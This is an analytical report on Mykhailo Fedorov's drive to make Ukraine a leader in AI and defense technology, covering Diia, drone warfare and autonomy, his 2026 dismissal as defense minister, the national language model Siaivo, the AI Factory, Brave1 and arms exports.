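# Mykhailo Fedorov's ambition for Ukraine as an AI and defense-technology leader

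## Who Fedorov is and what he set out to do

Mykhailo Fedorov (born 1991) is a Ukrainian politician who ran Ukraine's digital ministry from August 2019 to January 2026 and its defense ministry from 14 January to 15 July 2026. As digital minister he put passports, tax payments and business registration onto a phone app. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, he applied much the same methods to supplying the army with drones. President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed him from the defense ministry, and a month of street protests followed. Fedorov now holds no government post in Ukraine. He has advised Italy's defense minister since late August 2026 and co-owns a new weapons company.

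He set Ukraine three public goals. The first is to rank among the world's three leading countries in AI by 2030, which goes with WINWIN, the national innovation strategy drawn up under him. The second is to build a defense-tech industry of start-ups and technology firms that sells weapons, software and other military equipment abroad. He was already describing his plans for the country's defense potential in a June 2022 interview, which Nahaylo (2026) republished in *Who Is Mykhailo Fedorov?* after the dismissal. In 2023 the government launched Brave1, a body that funds defense-tech developers. The third goal is to make Ukraine the place where allies test and train military AI. As defense minister in 2026, he pursued it by opening a center, with British support, to train models on real combat data.

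### The digital ministry

Fedorov comes from Vasylivka, a town in the southeast that Russia now occupies. After graduating in 2014, he founded a digital marketing agency, through which he promoted the shows of Zelensky's production company, Kvartal 95, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine’s most effective defense minister?*. He also ran for parliament that year, 166th on the list of a party that won 0.42% of the vote. In 2019 he left the agency to run the digital side of Zelensky's presidential campaign. That August, aged 28, he became the first head of a new ministry. He took on the innovation, education and science brief in March 2023 and became first deputy prime minister in July 2025.

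His founding program, the "state in a smartphone", aimed by 2024 to put every government service online, run a fifth of them without any official's involvement, and have citizens fill in one form for each "life situation", such as the birth of a child. The app and portal, called Diia, launched in February 2020, less than six months after he took office, and had 23 million users by October 2025. The portal offers more than 70 services, but that count doesn't show what share of all services is online, so it cannot settle whether he met the 100% target. He kept the habits he formed there in everything he did later. He names a figure in public, launches early and adds functions afterwards, and replaces officials' decisions with an online market where he can. At the defense ministry, that market was DOT-Chain Defence, a site through which military units obtain equipment. In 2026 it supplied 485,000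 drones and other items, worth 31.4 billion hryvnias (roughly $700 million).

### Drones, jamming and autonomy

Fedorov's military reputation rests on his work with drones. In 2022 he launched the Army of Drones with the General Staff and the state fundraising platform UNITED24. The program's purpose was to buy and maintain drones in large numbers and train their operators.

The typical weapon of this war is the first-person-view drone, a small aircraft carrying an explosive charge that a pilot steers using its camera feed. It costs a few hundred dollars, yet a good pilot can fly it into a moving truck or the entrance of a dugout. Camera drones circle above the front, so crews on both sides spot most movement near the line and can strike it within minutes. Cheap drones matter a great deal to Ukraine because it has fewer soldiers and shells than Russia, and drones can partly make up for both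 shortages.

A remotely piloted drone's weak point is its radio link, which carries commands from the pilot and video back. A jammer transmits noise on those frequencies. If the noise drowns out the pilot's signal at the drone's antenna, the commands stop arriving; if it drowns out the video, the pilot sees static. Either way, the drone usually misses. The link is most vulnerable in the last few hundred meters, because the target may carry its own jammer and because trees and hills block the signal as the drone dives. Jammers can also cut off satellite navigation.

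One remedy is to run the signal through a thin fiber-optic cable that unspools behind the drone. Jammers can't block the signal, but the cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag. The other remedy is to have AI software on the drone do part of the pilot's job.

Autonomy, the degree to which a weapon or vehicle carries out its task without a human operator, grows in steps from plain remote control:

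- With terminal guidance, the pilot flies to the target and marks it on the screen. Machine vision, software that recognizes objects in camera images, then holds the target in view and steers the final stretch. Jamming the radio link at that point achieves little, since the drone no longer needs it.
- With target recognition, the software itself picks out vehicles or people in the picture and proposes them to the operator, who confirms or refuses.
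- With visual navigation, the drone finds its way by comparing the ground below with stored images, so it can reach an area without satellite signals or a pilot's steering.
- With full autonomy, the drone searches for a target, selects it and attacks with no human decision after launch.

Developers define the levels of autonomy differently, and a single drone may combine several of these functions. The most important distinction in arguments about such weapons is between software that follows a target a person has chosen and software that chooses the target. Commercial incentives favor more autonomy. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who made pet cameras before the war, told Resilience Media that by late 2023 he had concluded that solving autonomy for individual drones was the most useful thing he could do. He founded a company, The Fourth Law, to work on it.

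In August 2026, Fedorov described the front line he wants, according to NV's *Fedorov reveals what he plans to do after leaving Ukraine's government* (2026). It would be saturated with sensors that detect approaching infantry and immediately trigger reconnaissance and a strike, and Ukrainian assault troops would enter enemy-held ground only after robots and drones. The plan is meant to remove people from danger, but it does not specify how much of the decision to strike he would leave to a machine.

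### Six months as defense minister

Fedorov opened his term with an unusually frank admission that two million Ukrainians were evading mobilization and 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave. His strategy, Air-Land-Economy, again consisted largely of targets. Air defenses were to intercept 95% of incoming weapons. On the ground, Ukraine was to kill 50,000 Russian soldiers a month, a rate he thought could undermine Moscow's ability to keep fighting.

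The results were mixed by his own measures. Ukrainian air defenses regularly engaged more than 90% of cruise missiles and attack drones, the Kyiv Independent found, but ballistic missiles remained very hard to stop because interceptors were scarce. Monthly Russian losses barely changed, from 34,544 killed or severely wounded in December 2025, before he arrived, to 35,203 in April 2026, according to Ukraine's tracking system. The April figure is about 70% of the target for deaths alone, even though it includes the severely wounded.

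In February Fedorov persuaded Elon Musk to cut off unauthorized Russian use of Starlink, the satellite internet service that both armies relied on, and Ukrainian commanders said this helped their counterattacks in the southeast. In May he launched "Logistics Lockdown", a campaign of medium-range drone strikes on Russian supply routes, with 5 billion hryvnias ($112 million) for the drones. The Kyiv Independent credits the campaign with effectively severing the land route to occupied Crimea, where fuel, power and water ran short. Fedorov shares the credit for this. The campaign's main drone, the Hornet, came from a company belonging to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Ukraine had been striking Crimea since 2022. But Fedorov had cultivated Schmidt for years, and that relationship helped engineers adapt the drone quickly.

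He was also trying to change the army. In June he announced that fixed-term contracts would replace open-ended service and that combat pay for infantry would rise from $2,200 to about $7,000 a month. Competitive bidding cut the price of one large order of artillery shells by 16%. He had not finished overhauling the draft offices, one of the main tasks Zelensky had given him, and soldiers who had served since 2022 were still waiting for a way to leave the army.

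### The dismissal of July 2026

On 14 July parliament accepted Prime Minister Yulia Svyrydenko's resignation, which automatically ended her ministers' terms. The next day Zelensky announced that Fedorov would not return. The public learned his reasons largely from lawmakers who had met him behind closed doors. According to Meduza's *Ukrainian Defense Minister Mykhailo Fedorov stopped rubber-stamping the General Staff’s requests*, he told them that Fedorov and the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, had different visions of the war, and that Fedorov had failed to coordinate procurement with the General Staff and had not delivered the promised mobilization reform. One participant recalled the president saying, "They live in two different worlds." Zelensky reportedly added that he would ideally replace both men but could not do so at the same time.

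Fedorov and his critics disagreed about how to choose weapons and judge military operations. Traditionally the General Staff decided what the army needed and the ministry's agency bought it. Nieczypor (2026), in *Zelensky vs Fedorov*, an analysis for the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, writes that from March 2026 the staff could only set technical specifications for drones, while purchases depended on each model's combat record in a digital system. Fedorov wanted to extend this principle to other weapons and to judge operations by such data too. His critics replied that he was making the assessment of combat depend on algorithms that ignored conditions on the ground. The objection has some force, since a database of confirmed hits will favor what drones can film. But it does not justify keeping the old arrangement, in which some firms used informal contacts to sell overpriced or substandard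 goods.

Fedorov responded at a press conference on 16 July. He said he had proposed removing both Syrskyi and the chief of the General Staff, Andrii Hnatov, and that when Zelensky refused, he had agreed to work with Syrskyi, but his initiatives were blocked. On mobilization, he pointed out that the draft offices belonged to the Ground Forces, under the General Staff, and not to his ministry. In his farewell statement, carried by Radio Svoboda's *Федоров підтвердив свою відставку*, he said his one regret was that he had not been more decisive in firing people who slowed the changes.

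Nieczypor thinks that the feud was a pretext, that the president wanted to remove a potential rival, and that parts of the military and the arms industry wanted to stop the anti-corruption drive. The evidence for the rivalry is weakened by a disagreement over whether the public trusted Fedorov more than Zelensky. Nieczypor says it did, citing 50% trust in Fedorov in a June poll by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology. But Chatham House's *How the dismissal of Ukraine’s popular defence minister backfired for Zelenskyy* (2026) cites the same institute's finding that trust in Fedorov rose from 38% to 50% over six months, while trust in Zelensky held steady at 61–62%. If those figures are right, Fedorov was gaining on the president but had not passed him. Chatham House also suspects a political motive, and points to a pattern of Zelensky sidelining popular officials.

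Several thousand people, including serving soldiers, protested in Kyiv and other cities on 16 July. Pavlo Yelizarov, the deputy air force commander whom Fedorov had appointed in January, resigned. On 21 July Zelensky also removed Syrskyi, which he had reportedly said he could not do, and replaced him with Mykhailo Drapatyi, a general widely seen as Fedorov's ally. After that, the feud between Fedorov and Syrskyi could no longer explain keeping Fedorov out. Fedorov wanted only the defense ministry. *Thanks No Thanks* (Chiu and Zakharchenko, 2026) reported that Zelensky offered him other posts, including deputy prime minister for military innovations, and that he declined them on 23 July.

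He then damaged his own cause on 18 August, a month into the protests, by releasing a video that called for elections despite the war and alleged corruption in Zelensky's team. Ukraine cannot constitutionally hold elections under martial law, and many of his own supporters thought the call was a mistake. The crowds stopped coming, according to Meduza's *Ukrainians marched for a month to get Mykhailo Fedorov his job back* (2026). Within days he was urging preparation for postwar elections instead.

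Parliament confirmed Yevhenii Khmara as defense minister on 19 August, after a month as acting minister. Orlova (2026) notes in *Former SBU Special Forces Chief Takes Over Ukraine’s Defense Ministry* that Khmara had commanded the special operations center of the SBU, Ukraine's security service, and overseen its long-range operations. He also helped plan the "SpiderWeb" drone attack on Russian bomber bases, so his appointment does not suggest a retreat from drones. Oleksandr Bornyakov had taken over the digital ministry in January, when Fedorov moved to defense.

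Fedorov's only known government role since his dismissal is advising Italian Defense Minister Guido Crosetto on defense innovation. Crosetto called him the day after the dismissal, according to *Ukraine dismissed its defense minister in July* (Mukhina, 2026), and on 28 August Fedorov agreed to become his adviser. He remains based in Kyiv and puts most of his effort into private ventures, chiefly Mission Defense Partners, the weapons company he founded with Yelizarov, and a planned investment fund. The latest news of him is a Bloomberg report, relayed on 5 December in *Оборонный стартап экс-министра Федорова может получить $1 млрд инвестиций* (Severyn, 2026), which covers the company's search for investors and mentions no new public office.

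## Among the top three countries in AI by 2030

The top-three goal accompanies WINWIN, the innovation strategy that the Cabinet of Ministers approved on 31 December 2024. Fedorov's ministry wrote it with the education ministry and the Better Regulation Delivery Office, a Ukrainian policy organization. Digital State UA's *WINWIN*, a guide on a government website, lists the strategy's 14 sectors: defense, medicine, biotechnology, education, government services, farming, semiconductors, AI, virtual and augmented reality, space, unmanned vehicles, green technology, cybersecurity and the "fluid economy" (cross-border digital business).

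Under WINWIN the government promised each sector a center of excellence, a specialist team that tries out technologies and puts them to use. It also promised less regulation and easier access to finance. For AI, deregulation has so far meant mainly a "sandbox", in which start-ups test products with official and expert help before binding rules exist. The guide sets aims for the sectors, such as the world's most efficient digital government, but no numerical targets. Figures for AI came later, in a separate strategy. WINWIN's stated purpose is to make Ukraine a regional technological leader, so the top-three goal is far more ambitious than the plan it accompanies.

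### Third in what?

Fedorov and his colleagues never settled what Ukraine was to be third in. The wording changed from one announcement to the next, and each version calls for a different measure:

- "AI integration and implementation" is the mission on the Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine* portal. The ministry has used this wording since early 2025 and still displayed it in October 2026. It covers use by anybody, so the natural measure is the share of people, firms and public bodies using AI.
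- In April 2025 Oleksandr Bornyakov, then Fedorov's deputy, spoke of the "AI development and integration level in the public sector", in the Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Ministry of Digital presented analytics of AI sectoral direction within WINWIN* (2025). On this version only the state's own AI counts.
- In August 2025 Fedorov promised a top-three place in "AI development and implementation", as Euromaidan Press reported in *Ukraine's AI Factory sets course for global top 3 by 2030*. "Development" brings in models, research and AI companies, where the United States and China are far ahead.
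- At a summit in Kyiv on 4 November 2025 the wording was "AI development and public sector integration", according to Digital State UA's *WINWIN Summit 2025*. A country could do well on one half and badly on the other, and the ministry did not explain how to weigh them.
- In March 2026 the ministry chose "artificial intelligence adoption" in *The Path to AI Development by 2030* (2026), its announcement of the draft AI strategy. Surveys of firms and households could measure that. Bornyakov, quoted in the same announcement, again limited the goal to the public sector.

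Fedorov explained the goal most fully around the launch of the state's AI assistant in September 2025. He wanted Ukraine to be among the three countries that had "maximally and practically implemented" AI that solves problems, UNN reported in *Fedorov on beneficial AI in Ukraine*. His examples were public services built on AI and laws written with its help. This reading of the goal is the most favorable to Ukraine, because the government can act on it directly without building the world's best models.

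The strategy drafts don't contain the top-three goal. In the version prepared for the cabinet in June 2026, *Стратегія розвитку штучного інтелекту в Україні на період до 2030 року*, Ukraine aims for "leading positions" in using AI in government and defense, and for the top ten in the digital transformation of education, science, health care, energy and farming. Oksana Ferchuk, who became digital minister that summer, told a parliamentary committee hearing on 20 August 2026 that she wanted Ukraine to take one of the top places in AI readiness rankings. She said her key measure would be a rise in those rankings by the end of 2027.

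### Where Ukraine ranks

The same cabinet draft gives Ukraine's position in several indexes that officials plan to use as yardsticks.

| Index | What it counts | Ukraine's place | Places from third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Insights, Government AI Readiness | How well prepared governments are to use AI in public services | 41st (2025) | 38 |
| International Monetary Fund, AI Preparedness | Digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation across the economy | 62nd (2023) | 59 |
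| United Nations, Online Services | Government services available online, whether or not they use AI | 5th (2024) | 2 |

Ukraine is close to third place only in the index that does not measure AI. Its Oxford Insights ranking is more encouraging than it looks, because Ukraine rose 13 places in a year, from 54th. At that pace it would reach the top three by 2028, but it is unlikely to keep that up. According to the draft, Ukraine scores relatively well on governance and ethics but worse on infrastructure, innovation and business use of AI, which take longer to improve than policy documents do.

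None of these indexes ranks countries by the AI they produce. In Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukrainian artificial intelligence is on the home stretch* (2025), Volodymyr Kulinich, head of the AI laboratory at the Kyiv School of Economics, gave a rough judgment that few countries apart from the United States and China have full capabilities for developing AI. He was more hopeful about Ukraine's ability to apply AI, since the country has the specialists.

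### The center and the assistant

The WINWIN AI Center of Excellence, the first of the planned sector centers, opened inside the digital ministry in early 2025 and builds AI products for the state. The ministry reported in *A year of AI-driven transformation* (2026) that its support chatbot resolves more than 90% of inquiries and that AI has cut the review of digital documents from weeks to 72 hours. The center's first head, Danylo Tsvok, had left by June 2026, and Roman Kyslyi, a computer scientist who had worked at Deloitte and Visa, was in charge.

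The center's best-known product is Diia.AI, an assistant on the Diia portal that the ministry announced in May 2025 and launched that September. It runs on Google's commercial Gemini model. A user can type a request for an income certificate instead of looking for the right form, and the assistant fills in the data and sends the document to the user's email and account. More than 200,000 people had used it by February 2026, under 1% of Diia's users.

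The range of services is also narrow. The cabinet draft lists one AI-based service on the portal in 2026, with targets of 50 by 2028 and 100 by 2030. By October the ministry was also advertising credit histories through the assistant. In February it had promised to bring Diia.AI to the phone app "soon", but in August officials told the parliamentary committee that the app and the portal still ran separate chats and that merging them was a big engineering task. Accuracy matters more as the assistant takes on official business. Asked about errors, Fedorov put the rate of hallucination, meaning invented answers, at 5–7% and called it small compared with the time saved. That rate may be acceptable for a first draft that a lawyer will check, but it is high for a benefits claim.

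### The AI Factory

AI models are trained and run on specialized chips, and Ukraine's government owns very few. Fedorov's remedy, presented in August 2025, is the AI Factory, a state computing center with clusters of graphics processors, software for training and running models, access to data, and courses for specialists. In November the ministry announced a joint initiative with Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. The AI Factory is meant to process and store all critical data from citizens and government agencies inside the country, according to the OECD's entry *AI Factory* (2026).

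A year after the announcement, the project was at an early stage. Ferchuk told the committee that her staff had installed the equipment and begun comparing how models perform on it and in commercial clouds. Her deputy, Valeriia Koval, said that the AI tools in Mriia, the state's school app, still used Google. Under the strategy, the factory would be fully operational only by the end of 2028, dev.ua reported in *AI Factory", 30,000 specialists and 500 times more powerful calculations*.

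The same plan would raise the state's computing power for AI from 0.1 to 50 petaflops (quadrillion calculations a second) by 2030, a 500-fold increase. The target is still modest by international standards. One Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022, performs about one petaflop at the precision commonly used to train AI, so about 50 of them would meet the target. If officials are counting at the higher precision used for scientific computing, they would need around 750. The largest AI companies train their models on more than 100,000 such chips.

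Private money may add more. In June 2026 the mobile operator Kyivstar signed a memorandum with the Economy Ministry on domestic AI computing, according to *Ukraine plans domestic AI computing capacity with Kyivstar* (Lo Nostro and Marchandon, 2026). Kyivstar's chief executive, Oleksandr Komarov, said the first phase would be 3–5 megawatts or more and cost tens of millions of dollars, which the parent company, VEON, would help finance. A memorandum does not commit anyone to build, and the first phase would be small compared with large AI data centers elsewhere, which draw hundreds of megawatts.

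### The national language model

In *Why Does Ukraine Need Its Own LLM?*, Fedorov argued that Ukraine needed "a seat at the table" in the AI race for the sake of its economy, schools and weapons. Its own large language model (LLM) was meant to show that it had one. In June 2025 the ministry signed a memorandum with Kyivstar, which pays for and develops the model. The state coordinates experts, helps assemble the data and will own the result.

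The team is adapting Gemma, a family of models that Google lets others download and modify, rather than training a model from scratch. Engineers adjust the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into fragments, so that it handles Ukrainian words efficiently. They then train the model further on Ukrainian texts and tune it on examples of good answers. A committee of more than 70 specialists evaluates the model on language, history, law and science, according to InternetUA's *Від "Дії" до "Мрії"* (2026). The state archives alone have supplied over 10 terabytes of material, some of it still on paper.

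Kyslyi explained the reasoning to 24 Kanal in *"Від цього залежить наше майбутнє"* (Shevchenko, 2026). Commercial models are trained mostly on English text, and they absorb Russian propaganda because there is far more Russian than Ukrainian text online. With too little Ukrainian to learn from, a model pieces words together into stilted phrases. More good Ukrainian data would help with both problems.

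The schedule for the national LLM has slipped repeatedly. The ministry first promised a version by December 2025. Fedorov then announced a beta test for spring 2026, UNN reported in *Ukrainian LLM to enter beta testing in spring 2026*. Bornyakov blamed legal and technical problems collecting data, according to dev.ua's *The start of the national LLM is being slowed down*. In March, 136,090 people voted on a name in the Diia app, and Siaivo ("radiance") won. The open test planned for late spring didn't happen. By June the team had only a trial model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), Pylypiv (2026) found in *"Сяйво" не зійшло за графіком*. The team built it to rehearse the process before paying for a larger one, and the ministry put it into closed testing that month. The next deadline was mid-November, but in August Ferchuk moved it to the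 end of December for a test version and January 2027 for public access, Економічна правда reported in *Мінцифри планує відкрити публічний доступ до національної LLM "Сяйво" у січні 2027*.

INSAIT, a Bulgarian institute in Sofia, has already released open Ukrainian models with 12 and 27 billion parameters, also adapted from Gemma, along with a free public chat. Users had downloaded the previous version of its models more than 54,000 times. Ukrainian developers who want an open model in their own language therefore no longer have to wait for Siaivo, though Siaivo could still prove better because its makers have archives and state data that outsiders lack.

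### A strategy without approval

The document meant to unite these projects has not taken effect. The ministry presented a first draft in November 2025 and opened a fuller one to public comment from 30 March to 14 April 2026. The June version for the cabinet leaves the approval date and number blank. On 20 August, Ferchuk told parliament that her ministry was still working on it, and the government has announced no approval since. Lawmakers and officials are also drafting an AI law, which the ministry expected to have ready by the end of 2026, according to Glavcom's *Україна отримає закон про ШІ і власну мовну модель* (2026).

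Some of the targets look out of reach. Only 4.6% of Ukrainian firms used any AI in 2025, and the government wants 75% of those with more than ten employees to do so by 2030. It took the figure from the European Union, whose goal is looser because it also counts firms that use only cloud computing or big-data analysis. The goal for specialists has already fallen from 50,000 in the March announcement to 30,000 in the version awaiting approval. Ukraine had 6,100 in late 2025, up 17% in two years, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Who is building Ukrainian AI* (2025). At that rate it would have about 9,000 by the end of 2030, and reaching 30,000 would take growth of nearly 40% a year.

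### Is the goal realistic?

Tsvok, then still chief AI officer, made the case for this goal in January 2026. He argued in *AI agents, WIN-WIN partnerships and a homegrown LLM* (2026) that Ukraine's assets are speed of execution and talent, and that foreign companies gain from working with a government that can put their products in front of millions of people. The strategy also cites Ukraine's experience of using AI in combat and the state's record online. The UN ranked Ukraine first in the world for digital participation by citizens in 2024, and it was among the top four European countries for open data in 2025.

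The record only partly supports Fedorov on speed. The ministry had Diia.AI running within months of announcing it, using an existing Google model. Siaivo, which required Ukraine to gather data and train a model itself, is more than a year late on the current schedule. Ukraine's lead in digital services is uneven too. Euromaidan Press reported in 2025 that only 32% of public services would be fully digital by 2026.

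Much of the case against this goal comes from the government's own papers. In April 2025, the ministry listed weak funding, missing infrastructure and emigration as obstacles. It described the problems more frankly in its March 2026 draft, *Стратегія розвитку штучного інтелекту України на період до 2030 року*. Ukraine spends about 0.3% of its economic output on research and development, compared with 2.3% in the EU. Wartime destruction has turned it from an electricity exporter into a country with regular shortages, a serious handicap for data centers. Senior lecturers and doctoral students have left since 2022, so fewer people remain to train the next specialists. Ukraine's current specialists work mostly in computer vision, which is useful for drones, and have limited experience with language models. The strategy would provide no separate budget to address these problems.

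Patrycja Sokalska-Pomacho, a regional director at Nvidia, also said in June 2026 that Ukraine lacked the computing infrastructure to keep the value of its data in the country. Nvidia sells such infrastructure, but the state's computing capacity of 0.1 petaflops supports her claim.

Reliance on foreign models is a weaker objection for Gemma than for Gemini. Gemini is a commercial service, and Google could change its terms or price. Ukraine can copy Gemma and run it on its own machines, so a finished Siaivo in a working AI Factory would free the state from at least some of that dependence. Kyslyi accepts that Ukraine will struggle to match OpenAI or Anthropic on quality, but he argues that open models are now good enough for most tasks and that connecting them to the right Ukrainian data matters more than the choice of model. This is a sensible plan for using AI in government, but it means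 giving up the top-three place in developing AI that Fedorov had promised less than a year earlier.

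## A defense industry that sells abroad

Fedorov started from a much stronger position in weapons than in AI. The army needed huge numbers of drones immediately, and engineers across the country were already building them. YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026) reports that, by his count, Ukraine had more than 700 drone makers by September 2026. Selling abroad was harder than building the industry, because for more than three years the state gave almost nobody permission to export. Lifting that restriction was up to Zelensky. Fedorov worked mainly on supply, looking for developers, paying for prototypes and courting investors.

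### From an idea to an army order

Brave1 gave small firms a way to sell to the army even if they had no contacts there. The process usually begins with a technical task, a description of a military problem such as attack drones that fly too fast for existing interceptors. Developers submit products, and military experts judge whether the army could use them. The best can win grants. Trials follow, first on a range and then with units at the front. If a product passes, the Defense Ministry gives it a stock number, a step called codification, and the army can then buy it with state money. In September 2026 the ministry reported that the army had accepted another 650 types of drone, including 238 strike copters and 231 models steered through fiber-optic cable, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Former Ukrainian defense minister unveils 'Army of Robots'*.

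The grants came to about $53 million by July 2025. Fedorov wrote in a column, while he was still digital minister, that Brave1 had gathered more than 3,400 developments from some 1,500 manufacturers. The grants would average about $35,000 per manufacturer, enough for a prototype but not for a production line. UNITED24 Media's *We know the war from the battlefield, not offices* calls Brave1 the largest angel investor in Ukrainian defense tech, though Brave1 gives grants and an angel investor buys a stake in a young firm. Private investors weren't putting in much either. Two of the country's larger deals, listed in the consultancy EY's investor guide *Navigating Ukraine defense tech market*, were $670,000 for Farsight Vision, which makes 3D maps for drones, and $320,000 for Mantis Analytics, which monitors information with AI.

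Army orders matter far more to a young firm than a grant does. In April 2025 Fedorov's ministry opened Brave1 Market, an online shop where units choose equipment themselves. In an announcement carried by Brave1, Fedorov called it the "Amazon for the military" and argued that soldiers often didn't know about products that could already help them. Units can pay with ePoints, which they earn for confirmed strikes and reconnaissance, and for deliveries and evacuations by robot. Manufacturers can track how their equipment performs in combat.

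Units placed more than 590,000 drone orders through the market between January and September 2026, The Jerusalem Post reported. They ordered interceptors most often but spent the most on bombers. Orders for fixed-wing attack drones reached six times their January level in the peak month. Being able to change orders quickly helps the army, which can drop a weapon as soon as the Russians learn to stop it, but a sudden fall in orders hurts a manufacturer that has just hired staff and bought parts. Foreign customers would give manufacturers a second source of income.

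### Pledges and sales

Fedorov's announcements about foreign money mostly concerned investment in Ukrainian firms, and promised investment is weak evidence that anyone abroad is buying the weapons. On 11 July 2025, at a conference in Italy on Ukraine's recovery, he announced BraveTech EU, a joint program with the European Union for Ukrainian and European start-ups. Novyny.LIVE's *Ukraine and EU launch fund for defense startups* puts its size at 100 million euros. That is more than twice what Brave1 had given out in grants by then, though European firms can also compete for the money.

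Two months later, foreign investors pledged more than $100 million for Ukrainian start-ups at Defense Tech Valley, Brave1's investor conference in Lviv. The pledges were for future investments, which funds make one company at a time after checking its accounts and technology. In a more definite deal the same week, Swarmer, whose software lets one operator control a group of drones, raised $15 million.

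The best evidence of foreign demand comes from the United States. In early 2026 the Ukrainian company SkyFall, competing through a British partner, Skycutter, won the opening round of Drone Dominance with its Shrike attack drone. The Pentagon runs this contest to find cheap attack drones it can buy in bulk. The win is stronger evidence than a pledge because American soldiers tested the drones alongside competitors' models, and the contest leads to orders. But Ukraine does not receive all the revenue from a sale through a British firm, and winning one round does not guarantee orders in the next.

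European governments have mostly paid for Ukrainian weapons that stay in Ukraine. Under the "Danish model", a foreign government pays a Ukrainian factory and the Ukrainian army gets the product. "Build With Ukraine" is the Ukrainian government's name for joint ventures with foreign manufacturers, usually with production abroad. Jacoby (2026), in *Partnering with Ukraine*, a report for the London School of Economics, found only a handful of government-sponsored joint ventures and called the initiatives "fledgling". Both arrangements bring in money that Ukraine's budget lacks without requiring Ukraine to give up weapons it needs. The joint ventures also put production out of easy reach of Russian missiles.

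Germany and Ukraine signed further defense agreements in April 2026, and the EU-Ukraine Defence Industrial Partnership is meant to link the EU and Ukrainian defense industries. How much these arrangements help Ukrainian exporters will depend on the orders that follow.

### Permission to export

After the invasion, Ukraine stopped granting the permits that every arms export requires, though it never passed a law against exporting arms during the war. Few people objected at first, since the army needed everything the country could make. By 2025, factories could make more than the army could pay for. Officials put the industry's capacity at about $35 billion a year, and the budget covered less than half of it.

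Manufacturers argued that idle factories were a military problem as well as a commercial one. A firm without orders loses engineers, sometimes to competitors abroad, and cannot pay to develop the next version of its product. Foreign orders would keep production lines running, spread fixed costs over more units and bring in taxes that the state could spend on weapons.

In September 2025, Zelensky announced a policy he called controlled export, which let firms sell abroad with government permission but put the army's needs first. In November he promised sales offices in Berlin and Copenhagen, and in February 2026 he said Ukraine would have ten export centers in Europe by the end of the year. Zelensky was the one who publicly made the decision, but Fedorov benefited because it made the start-ups he supported more attractive to investors.

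A year after Zelensky's announcement, manufacturers, including Fedorov himself, were still asking for easier export rules. Mission Defense Partners, his company with Pavlo Yelizarov, has production facilities that can employ up to 1,000 people, but in November 2026 they were running at 30% of capacity, according to Militarnyi's *Former Defense Minister Fedorov and Lasar’s Group Founder Launch Company* (2026). The founders want simpler procedures for sales to EU and NATO countries. This is only one company, and its owners would benefit from the change, but if such well-connected founders find the procedure too slow, small firms probably do too.

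The main objection to exports is that a country short of weapons shouldn't sell them. Supporters reply that selling drones the state cannot afford to order takes nothing from the front, because those drones would otherwise not be built. This argument holds where money limits production. It is weaker where firms are short of engineers, motors or cameras, because foreign orders then compete with the army's for them. Such competition is most likely for interceptor drones, which Ukrainian units order more than anything else and which other countries under drone attack also want. Officials therefore need to decide product by product, which is slow, and some of what exporters complain about results from putting the army first.

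Ukraine might also use exports to get things it cannot make. The Kyiv Independent's *Fedorov offers drone technology to US in exchange for Patriots* reports that in August 2026 he offered to help Washington "build an army of drones" in return for interceptors for Patriot, the American air-defense system that can stop ballistic missiles. Fedorov had been out of office for six weeks and could not commit Ukraine to anything, but the idea is sound because Ukraine is short of interceptors and has more experience with cheap drones than the United States does.

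### The fund and the company

Fedorov made that offer on a trip to Washington to raise money. He wanted venture capitalists, private investors and American technology companies to back a fund that would both invest in Ukrainian start-ups and create new companies. He told the Financial Times that it was "not exactly a classic venture fund." It would begin with battlefield robots, interceptors fast enough to catch Russia's jet-powered attack drones, and cheap missiles with AI.

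On 1 September, Alex Karp, chief executive of the American data company Palantir, became the first investor to back Fedorov publicly (Defense News, 2026, *Ousted Ukrainian defense chief lands Palantir CEO as first investor*). The sum is undisclosed, and Karp appears to be investing his own money rather than Palantir's (Lunden, 2026, *Out of the Ministry and into the VC hotseat*). Fedorov also met investors from Cerberus Capital Management and Squadra Ventures, but neither firm had confirmed that it would take part. Back in Ukraine on 9 September, he said the fund would be based in Kyiv and would be the country's largest for defense tech. It did not yet have a name, size or launch date (Mukhina, 2026, *We found the key to the Russians*).

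The company has moved faster than the fund, largely because it started with a factory. The factory used to supply drones to Lasar's Group, a National Guard unit Yelizarov founded. The company's main new product is to be a missile that can shoot down Shaheds in rain, fog and strong wind. Shaheds are the long-range attack drones Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. Yelizarov's target price is $20,000–25,000 per missile, according to InternetUA's *Mission Defense Partners хоче збивати «шахеди» ракетою за $25 тисяч* (2026). The company is also working on a radar-guided missile with a range of up to 15 kilometers and on ways to guide drones in flight. In November Yelizarov showed an interceptor drone.

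The outside money was less certain. InternetUA reported that Fedorov's team had held talks in Italy and the United States, including with Palantir, but had signed no deal as of 11 November. In early December, while the company was still looking for investors, Bloomberg raised the prospect of $1 billion in investment, ten times what foreign investors had pledged to all Ukrainian start-ups at Defense Tech Valley.

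Others are seeking the same capital. Lunden's outlet, Resilience Media, reported in late November that Motanka, a Dutch fund, planned to raise 80 million euros for Ukrainian technology start-ups, including defense firms. It also reported that investment in European defense start-ups was on course to quadruple to $10.5 billion in 2026. With that much money available, Fedorov's difficulty will be showing investors why it should go through him, and his best argument is his contacts among soldiers, manufacturers and ministers.

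Those contacts also raise the sharpest questions about the venture. He was reading restricted information only weeks before he began raising money, Lunden points out, and he may profit handsomely from weapons for a war still under way. Radio Svoboda reported that he did not tell the Financial Times whether he would gain financially from the fund or what part he would play in running it. As a co-owner of Mission Defense Partners, he stands to gain if the company does well. The fund could add to this conflict of interest if it invested other people's money in the company or its suppliers. He could answer many of these questions by publishing who owns the fund and what rules it has for such investments.

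The company needs the same openness about its own arrangements, because competitors whose missiles lose to its missiles will want to know who ran the trials. Yelizarov owns about a third of the company, Fedorov is another owner, and they have not named the third owner. Soldiers from Lasar's Group will test its products. As minister, Fedorov called cheap anti-Shahed missiles a priority, and the company he now co-owns wants to sell them. None of this is evidence of wrongdoing, and the purpose of Brave1 was to bring developers and soldiers together.

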